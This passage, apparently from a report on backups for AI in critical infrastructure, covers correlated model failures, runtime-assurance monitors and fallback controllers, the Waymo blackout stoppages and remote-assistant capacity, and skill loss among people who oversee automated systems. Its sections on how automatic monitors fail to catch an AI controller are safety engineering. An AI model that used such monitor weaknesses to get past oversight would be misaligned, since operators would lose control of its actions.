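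In both groups, any two models share exactly one error, so the correlations are identical. At least one model in Group 2 answers each question correctly, so a system that could pick out the right answer would never fail, but a majority vote fails on three questions out of four. An operator therefore has to measure joint failures for the arrangement it plans to use.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote or selection among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. In a smaller test, none of four automatic methods for choosing the best model for each question clearly beat using the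 best single model throughout.

### One algorithm for everyone

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many organisations on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole harvest if every farm grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this reliance can do harm even when no shock makes the algorithm fail.

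In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining applicant on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the firms rank separately and disagree about who is best, the second firm still gets its own first choice, who is better on average than a second choice from an equally accurate list. Under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other firm does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if neither used it.

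Kim and colleagues tested a related concern with real CVs. Twenty simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With random rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' errors don't explain the whole gap. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in the hiring market it models.

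The comparison with a crop disease is more useful for hospitals and power grids, which don't usually compete for the same applicants. Two AI systems from different companies can share a weakness because they may have learned from the same data, run in the same cloud region or read the same weather feed. Many of the financial firms in the British survey depend on the same few cloud suppliers. Copies in different regions may also run the same software, so a faulty update can reach all of them. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November 2026 that lasted nearly 24 hours and reached 74 countries and territories. The cause was a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July on its network gateway servers.

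Attackers can exploit a shared weakness everywhere at once. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. A backup that uses the same encryption as the main system would not protect against an attack on that encryption.

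A supplier may also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to engineering, and running ten copies of its model does not protect a customer against that loss. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### How redundancy can make a system less safe

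Perrow, the political scientist Scott Sagan and the sociologist John Downer have argued that redundancy can reduce safety. Spares, and the equipment that compares copies or switches between them, add parts that can fail and make the system more complex. In the US ground stop, the backup copper line carried the flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

Workday, which runs payroll, timekeeping and other personnel software for more than 11,500 organisations, had a similar problem on the same day, 13 November 2026. It keeps a disaster-recovery site, a second set of computers that can take over if a main data centre fails. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes the company's notice to customers, which said that during a check of weekly maintenance, services at the recovery site "unexpectedly connected to Production databases" and left the data inconsistent. Workday then took the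 customers at one of its main data centres, WD1, offline.

Workday's system went down at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time. A spokesperson said that the company had restored service by 11 a.m. the next day, although Washington University in St. Louis did not close its own incident until almost 8 p.m. Hindustan Times' *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (2026) lists Walmart and Target among the customers that lost access to payroll, timekeeping and leave requests. The number of affected organisations is uncertain. Kerravala puts it at more than 10,000, but that is close to Workday's total number of customers, and Digital Matters found no figure from the company. One account mentions only WD1, while another mentions two data centres.

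This outage would not have happened without the recovery site. But Workday's *Resolved* (2026) shows that when the same data centre had trouble on 24 August, the company prepared to switch to disaster recovery in case its repairs failed. A fair judgement of the recovery site would have to count the outages it shortens as well as the ones it causes.

Redundancy can also hide faults. If a spare takes over smoothly, customers notice nothing, and staff may put off the repair. A spare that nobody uses can break without anyone knowing. Suppose a standby generator develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5% of the time, because each fault goes undetected for six months on average.

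People may rely on each other much as they rely on spare equipment. If two inspectors each miss 10% of faults independently, together they would miss 1%. But if each counts on the other to be careful and so misses 35%, together they would miss about 12%, more than one careful inspector would miss alone. Supporters of diverse software once made a comparable assumption about programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that, with enough versions voting, companies could buy their programs by mail order from hobbyists.

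Engineers can deal with much of this by including the switch, the voter and common causes in the reliability calculation instead of counting only the copies. If a faulty switch disables both copies 0.1% of the time, the pair in the first example fails 0.11% of the time instead of 0.01%, which is still far better than the 1% for a single copy. If the switch disables both 2% of the time, a single copy is better. The voter should therefore be much simpler than the things it compares, which is one attraction of simple fallback controllers.

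More frequent tests reveal hidden faults sooner. With monthly tests, the generator would be out of order about 0.4% of the time instead of 5%. Workday's outage shows that tests need safeguards, such as giving the recovery site no password or network route to live data during a test. Inspectors can record their findings separately before comparing them, so that a manager sees what each one misses.

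These answers work best for faults that somebody has thought of. An engineer can include a known switch in a calculation but can't assign a probability to a connection nobody knows exists. Redundancy therefore seems safest where the copies have few connections and each copy is simple enough to test thoroughly. A group of AI agents that read each other's messages before they vote has many connections, and each agent is hard to test thoroughly.

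### Measuring and paying for diversity

Chen suggests that before paying for a second model, an operator run all its candidate systems on the same past cases, including the difficult ones, and count how often they fail together. If the best model is right 92.3% of the time and at least one model in the group is right 96.7% of the time, then voting or selecting among them can gain at most 4.4 percentage points over the best model. If the extra models would cost more than that gain is worth, the operator can stop there. The count of joint failures must be large enough to give a reliable rate. Chen's 5.2% rate for mathematics rests on only 17 joint failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

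Rare joint failures are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a pair fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an operator needs about 3,000 cases without a joint failure. To show the same for one in a million cases, it needs about 3 million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require. A simulator can supply millions of cases, but only of situations that its designers included. It is safer to assume a common-cause share, such as 10%, and accept a lower figure only with good evidence.

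Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A grid operator could ask two AI systems, in separate questions, whether a line will be overloaded and whether it will stay within its limit. Because the test finds only contradictions, two models that consistently give the same wrong answer will pass, so passing does not rule out shared errors.

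Measures of how different two models look are less useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) covers 703 pairs of models and reports that properties of single models, such as the length of their answers, explain 58.6% of the variation in one such score. The operator should also list what each candidate depends on, including its base model, cloud region, data feeds, power and telecom links. Suppliers may not want to disclose all of this, so the operator should demand it before signing the contract.

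For the temperature problem, a second AI that reads the same weather feed would be a poor choice, even if it came from another company. A forecast based on different inputs, perhaps from the operator's own thermometers, would help more, even if it were less accurate on ordinary days. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise selects a group of models based on how their errors are related, as well as how well each performs alone.

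Writing *N* different versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code, and this expense long confined such diversity mostly to safety-critical systems. AI has made extra versions much cheaper to write, but an operator still has to test each one, keep it secure and train staff to use it. Suppose bad forecasts cost the invented region 10 million euros a year. A second AI from the same family costs 1 million a year and prevents 20% of the damage, a net gain of 1 million. A forecast from separate inputs costs 3 million and prevents 70%, a net gain of 4 million. If bad forecasts cost only 2 million a year, either option would cost more than it saved.

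That calculation covers only the buyer. A bank that chooses a slightly less accurate model to differ from 49 others bears the whole loss of accuracy, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the financial system. Banks that each choose sensibly for themselves will therefore probably choose less diversity than the system needs, unless a regulator requires more or somebody else helps to pay for it.

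## Automatic monitors, fallback controllers and safe states

Duplicating everything the main AI does is expensive, and the duplicate may fail in the same situations. A backup that only has to keep the system out of danger can be much simpler, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it works. The *Simplex architecture* pairs such a backup with a more capable controller that nobody can fully verify. *Runtime assurance* is the broader term for checking a controller while it runs and overriding it when necessary.

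The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper. Foo's slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise its main claim that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses two programs that sort a list to illustrate how a simple program can back up a complex one. Programmers have proved the slow program correct, but the fast one is too complex for a proof. They can still use the fast one if other software stops it from adding, changing or removing items and then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

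A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody knows the right command. Sha proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. If the system could become unstable, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without proof that it is right.

### The recoverable region and the switching rule

With an AI as the complex controller, each cycle has four steps:

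1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still bring the system to safety from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. If not, the fallback takes over.

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits. The switching rule hands control to the fallback before the system leaves that region. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues find the region by verifying the fallback alone, so the operator can replace the AI without repeating the verification.

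For example, take a power line at 80°C that heats by 2°C a minute towards a limit of 100°C. The fallback lowers the output of certain power stations, which takes four minutes to stop the heating. In that time the line gains another 8°C, so the monitor must switch by 92°C. If the sensor can read 3°C too low, it must switch at a reading of 89°C. In general,

switching temperature = limit − (heating rate × time the fallback needs) − sensor error.

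Further doubts lower the figure again:

| Assumption added to those above it | Switch at a reading of |
|---|---|
| Heating of 2°C a minute, fallback needs 4 minutes | 92°C |
| Sensor may read 3°C too low | 89°C |
| Monitor checks only once a minute | 87°C |
| Line may heat by 3°C a minute | 82°C |

With all these allowances, the AI could keep control for less than a minute from the starting temperature. A fallback that needed two minutes instead of four would raise the last figure to 88°C, so a faster fallback lets the AI keep control for longer without reducing safety.

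The prediction in step 2 is necessary because a single bad command could carry the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, but they left the prediction out when they used a neural network to balance a pendulum. They had little computing time, and their estimate of the region was cautious. The omission caused no problems in their experiments.

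Sha lists three conditions for this arrangement to work. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, both must run on time, and the fallback must work under every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti and colleagues ran the AI and the safety software on one chip, but in two isolated virtual machines. The pendulum needed a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest response from the AI's virtual machine took 3.98. The monitor therefore also checked for late responses, since a correct command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

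### Stopping or keeping a reduced service

Stopping is a good safe state for a machine that doesn't have to keep running. A train can wait at a red signal, and a pump that gives painkillers on request can usually pause without endangering the patient.

An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

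If the AI controlling a ventilator chose a dangerous air pressure and the backstop switched the machine off, a patient who cannot breathe without it could suffer brain damage within minutes. A better fallback would sound an alarm and deliver breaths at a fixed rate and pressure that a doctor has chosen for that patient. These settings are safe only for a time, because the patient's condition may change.

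For a power grid, "stop" could mean several things. Disconnecting everything would protect the equipment but cut power to hospitals. Disconnecting only the overheating line might overload its neighbours. Stopping only the AI, and leaving the power stations on their last instructions, would work briefly. If demand in the invented region is rising by 500 megawatts an hour and the stations have 100 megawatts in automatic reserve, the reserve lasts 12 minutes. After that, the grid needs a fallback that keeps adjusting output, such as the previous day's schedule corrected for the measured frequency. This would probably waste fuel, but it would keep supplying power.

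In the opinion piece *Mission-Critical AI*, Sardana (2026) recommends several levels between full automation and shutdown, including fixed rules, human supervision and controlled degradation. This seems sensible for infrastructure, although each level adds a transition that engineers have to test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on large general-purpose models in physical control, stresses that the safe controller does not have to match the advanced one's functions. Designers still have to decide which functions people cannot do without, and for how long.

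### Tests on aircraft, vehicles and grids

The most demanding physical test of the idea in recent years used a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, to check that the aircraft could still complete it within the limits. Guardrails then blends two commands instead of switching abruptly:

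command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its recoverable region, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. At the edge, *h* is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far inside the region, λ is close to zero.

A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a forbidden area. It completed all 14 test points, but the force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. This happened because Guardrails limited only the commanded force, and the aircraft's actuators responded in a more complicated way than Guardrails' simplified model assumed. A larger margin would have kept the force within the limit.

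These flights are good evidence that a monitor can overrule a skilled and uncooperative controller in real conditions. They are weaker evidence about AI, which might produce sequences of commands that no pilot would try. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of technology.

Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety software limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally sent a stop command. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software sent the command within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands. The software's limits slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

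The side protection was less independent of the network than this result suggests. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones small to avoid constant stops. They considered this safe because the network normally could not request more than 1 metre a second. The side protection therefore relied partly on the component that the architecture is meant to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit.

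The evidence for power grids comes from simulations. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, disconnected a line in a small simulated grid and measured how many of 200 time steps each controller survived. A "shield" simulated every proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed 98% of its capacity.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line load | Vetoes per run |
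|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Controller choosing from preselected actions, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but lines still overloaded. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaced a vetoed action with no action, which doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded after an outage. A veto therefore needs a fallback that can improve the situation. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the preprint still contains placeholder text and elsewhere describes a different response to a veto. On a larger simulated grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the one without a shield.

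### Unfamiliar conditions as a trigger

Engineers can't always calculate a recoverable region, especially for a large grid. They can instead have the system switch to a fallback controller when it detects conditions too different from the AI's training data. This is called out-of-range or out-of-distribution detection.

Zhang (2026) tested this in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, using a simulated local grid with 907 connection points. Several neural networks predict the result of each action the AI proposes. Their predictions mostly match in familiar conditions but tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones. When the divergence passes a threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over and chooses the cheapest action that keeps the grid within its limits.

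With a cautious threshold, the fallback took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the AI's excess cost from broken limits in critical situations. With a less cautious threshold, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%, so the extra six percentage points of protection required many more interventions. An operator might reasonably drop the AI if the fallback is in charge most of the time. However, the tests included many deliberately abnormal conditions, and an ordinary month would presumably need fewer switches. The AI's main advantage is speed, and the fallback plans only one period ahead.

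Unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily dangerous. Four standard detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well as Zhang's method did, but their scores had a slightly negative correlation with the AI's loss of performance, compared with 0.61 for Zhang's score. Even Zhang's score does not prove that the fallback can still recover the system. The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction, as other AI systems with similar training often do.

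### How automatic backstops fail

A monitor that reads the same sensor as the AI can make the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the safety software both used distances from one laser scanner. If the scanner failed to detect a glass door, neither would brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce such failures.

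False readings can also cause a protective function to create danger. In October 2008, a sensor unit on an Airbus A330 sent very high, incorrect values for the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight control computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed its nose down. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew stopped its descent.

A monitor also misses hazards it wasn't designed to check. The F-16's guardrails enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force but not on loss of speed, so the aircraft slowed rapidly in some tests. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises driving monitors for checking for collisions and safe manoeuvres but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. For example, an ambulance could avoid every obstacle but run out of charge before reaching the hospital.

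A monitor can detect some hazards only if it checks far enough ahead. In the invented region, the wrong forecast leaves the grid 400 megawatts short at six o'clock. If fast reserves can supply only 300 megawatts and other units need four hours to start, the grid leaves its recoverable region at two o'clock, while its frequency is still normal. A monitor that checks one minute ahead would approve every instruction until the shortage was about to begin.

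Physical damage can also shrink the recoverable region, because the fallback may no longer work as its designers assumed. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model, and a second switching rule based on that estimate. On the power line, such a monitor could detect that the wind had dropped and the line was heating faster than expected.

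A monitor can also switch to the fallback when it doesn't need to. Suppose one day in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those days but also flags 6% of ordinary ones, which is roughly the accuracy Zhang reports. Over 1,000 days it would flag nine or ten unfamiliar days and about 59 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Each false alarm adds a day of the fallback's waste, and staff may start to ignore the alarms or raise the threshold. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design in which the safe controller sends some information to the complex one, which reduces unnecessary switches. That connection could also carry faults, so it needs the same protection as the rest of the safety software.

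Returning control to the AI is risky because it may repeat the behaviour that triggered the switch. If the power line's monitor switches to the fallback at 89°C and returns control at 88°C, the AI could heat the line back to 89°C in half a minute. Engineers avoid this by setting a stricter condition for returning control. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control only below 0.1. After the rover made an emergency stop, a person had to approve the restart.

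Blending does not remove this problem. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control moved back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Singletary and colleagues could have made the backup stronger, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that blended designs are hard to certify formally.

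Finally, many backstops may act at once, as the data centres' did in the invented region. Testing a single site would never reveal this. If the sites had different thresholds, so that a shallow dip triggered only a quarter of them, the grid would lose 300 megawatts of demand instead of 1,200. A deep dip would still trigger them all. Reconnection needs to be staggered too. If every site reconnects at once, demand jumps by 1,200 megawatts, whereas random delays over half an hour would add an average of 40 megawatts a minute. Banks could have a similar problem if their trading systems used the same monitor and all withdrew from the market together.

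### Language models

A monitor can measure the temperature of a power line and detect when it is approaching its limit, but a language model's text has no comparable scale. The same instruction to open a particular circuit breaker may be right one day and cause a blackout the next. A fixed fallback is also hard to find. A language model can stop by refusing to answer, but this can do harm if a nurse or a control room urgently needs the information.

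The problem becomes easier if the monitor checks actions instead of words. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a design in which the learned controller proposes actions but can affect the physical system only while the monitor permits it. A grid operator could let a language model choose from a fixed list of commands with numerical values, then simulate each one as it would for any other controller, without having to judge the model's reasoning.

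Another method comes from Sha's painkiller pump, which as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does, because nobody can verify the patient who presses the button. A bank can similarly limit an AI agent's payments, whatever reason the agent gives. The limit has to cover totals as well as single payments, because an agent allowed to pay up to 10,000 euros at a time could send 9,000 euros a hundred times.

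For software agents, the rough equivalent of the recoverable region is the set of actions that staff can undo. Staff can recover a deleted file if a tested copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach, but they cannot undo sending confidential records to a stranger. An operator could let the agent perform reversible actions freely and require approval for the rest. This rule is less exact than a temperature limit because a reversible action can have irreversible effects. Staff can restore a deleted medication list in an hour, but a patient may receive the wrong drug in the meantime.

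Operators have weaker tools when the AI's product is text, such as medical advice. They can restrict answers to approved documents, block certain topics with fixed rules, or have a second model check the output. The two models may share mistakes, so the second one's approval does not prove safety the way a verified recoverable region does. Many organisations therefore keep AI out of the most dangerous decisions, as PJM does with running its grid.

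## People and manual operation as the backstop

Behind the automatic protections there is usually a person who can overrule the AI or run the service by hand. That person needs notice of the problem, time, information, authority, current skill and enough colleagues. Any of these can be missing, as in these cases from the invented grid region:

| What the person needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
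| Notice | A forecast of 7,600 megawatts looks normal, so no alarm sounds. |
| Time | When the frequency falls, it is too late to start units that need four hours. |
| Information | The screens freeze because the telecom network has lost power. |
| Authority | Only a manager may cut off a district, and the manager doesn't answer. |
| Current skill | Nobody on the shift has worked out dispatch instructions by hand for three years. |
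| Enough staff | Thirty power stations telephone a control room of four people. |

A regional blackout can cut off information, shorten the time staff have to respond and overload them all at once.

### The Waymo stoppages in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there, which treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

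The first lights failed at about noon. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems for the first few hours, although it began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and the answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

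Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way, and another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the requests surged, firefighters at the substation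 where the outage began had to move a Waymo that was blocking the street, so the backlog doesn't explain every incident.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline was the city's backup for dealing with stuck cars, but it was overloaded on the same evening as the remote assistants. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

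Waymo and the city agree on the main events but not on their scale. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA acknowledges that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

Disrupted phone connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted the mobile networks the cars use to reach their assistants. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time may be unable to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

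Tesla (2026), a competitor of Waymo, told the commission that its ride service completed every trip that day. Its cars had driver assistance and a person at the wheel, so no car had to wait for someone outside it to respond.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

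### How many people a surge needs

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. The 100 hourly requests create 200 minutes of work, which keeps about 3 people busy. If a blackout makes each car ask six times an hour, the 6,000 hourly requests create 12,000 minutes of work, which requires 200 people.

A cautious company might keep ten people on duty, three times as many as it usually needs. Together they can answer 300 requests an hour. Each answer lets a car drive for eight minutes before it needs another, so on average only 40 of the 1,000 cars are moving (300 × 8 / 60). The other 960 are stopped, with an average wait of more than three hours for an answer.

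These cars all depend on the same ten people, so 1,000 small uncertainties can combine into one large failure, even if each car drives well and their difficulties are mostly unrelated on ordinary days. A shared human backstop is a common dependency, like a shared cloud region or weather feed.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. At two minutes a request, 70 people could answer 2,100 requests an hour, or about two and a half for each of the 829 cars if all of them had been on the road at once and no other city had needed help. Nobody outside the company can check this estimate against the real load. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars.

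Sharing assistants between cities works well when emergencies strike one city at a time, but badly if a software fault or a failure at a mobile operator affects every city at once.

Hiring enough people for the worst evening is expensive, since nearly all of the 200 would have nothing to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars could handle nine out of ten of the extra situations alone, about 20 people would be enough. Waymo's changes follow this approach, but as a result, cars cross more dark intersections without anybody checking.

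The amount of safety lost this way depends on how often the assistants catch a mistake, and the assistants make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had said its software can reject an assistant's suggestions.

### What regulators did in 2026

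California divides oversight of robotaxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses them to carry paying passengers.

When the commission questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January, the company did not reveal how many cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size, and joint exercises to test them.

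On 28 April the California DMV adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, and give responders a way to move a car manually (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet. It published a first draft of the rules in August 2024, before the outage, but they cover a gap that the outage exposed. The DMV used to learn of stranded cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies now have to report them, including whether several cars stopped at once.

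The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). Three days later, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco reported that some ran out of power and needed towing (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If the reports are right, the backstop for the remote assistants failed a second time.

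The California Public Utilities Commission was less demanding. In May its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved an expansion of the service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December outage. The commission replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on the road is the DMV's responsibility and that policy objections belong in a separate proceeding. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), the first proposed decision in that proceeding, covers permits, airports and exemptions but not the emergency plans that San Francisco had requested.

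Some legislators prefer a fixed staffing ratio. An amended version of California's SB 1246 would require at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis, according to the Legislature's analysis, and an earlier version required one for every three. At one for every five, a fleet of 1,000 would need 200 people, the same number as in the surge example, and Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 600 instead of about 70. Such a ratio would probably cover a surge, but the company would pay for the extra staff every day and would have less reason to reduce how often its cars need help.

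Some evidence suggests that Waymo now acts sooner. On 18 November 2026 it reduced its fleet ahead of a storm and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., although one car still blocked a flooded intersection (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). But weather forecasts gave the company time to prepare, and a substation fire would come without that warning.

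### Losing skill and trusting too much

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away people's routine practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases that the designers could not automate. For example, control-room staff now make only about one in 25 of the balancing decisions they made before the Swiss autopilot took over.

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results for the examinations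 without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 after the introduction.

Critics point out that the study was not randomised. The season, a general trend or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop, though the drop remained after statistical adjustment. The plausible range for its size is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

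A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
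| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The trial was probably large enough to detect a lasting six-point drop among the experienced doctors. It was too small to show much about the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between doctors, it had less than an even chance of detecting a five-point drop in that group.

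Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish situation is more relevant to a backstop. A control room that loses its AI has to work without it immediately, so any recovery of skills over the following months would come too late.

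AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, concluded that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The same tool could teach trainees what to look for and also lead experts to stop looking.

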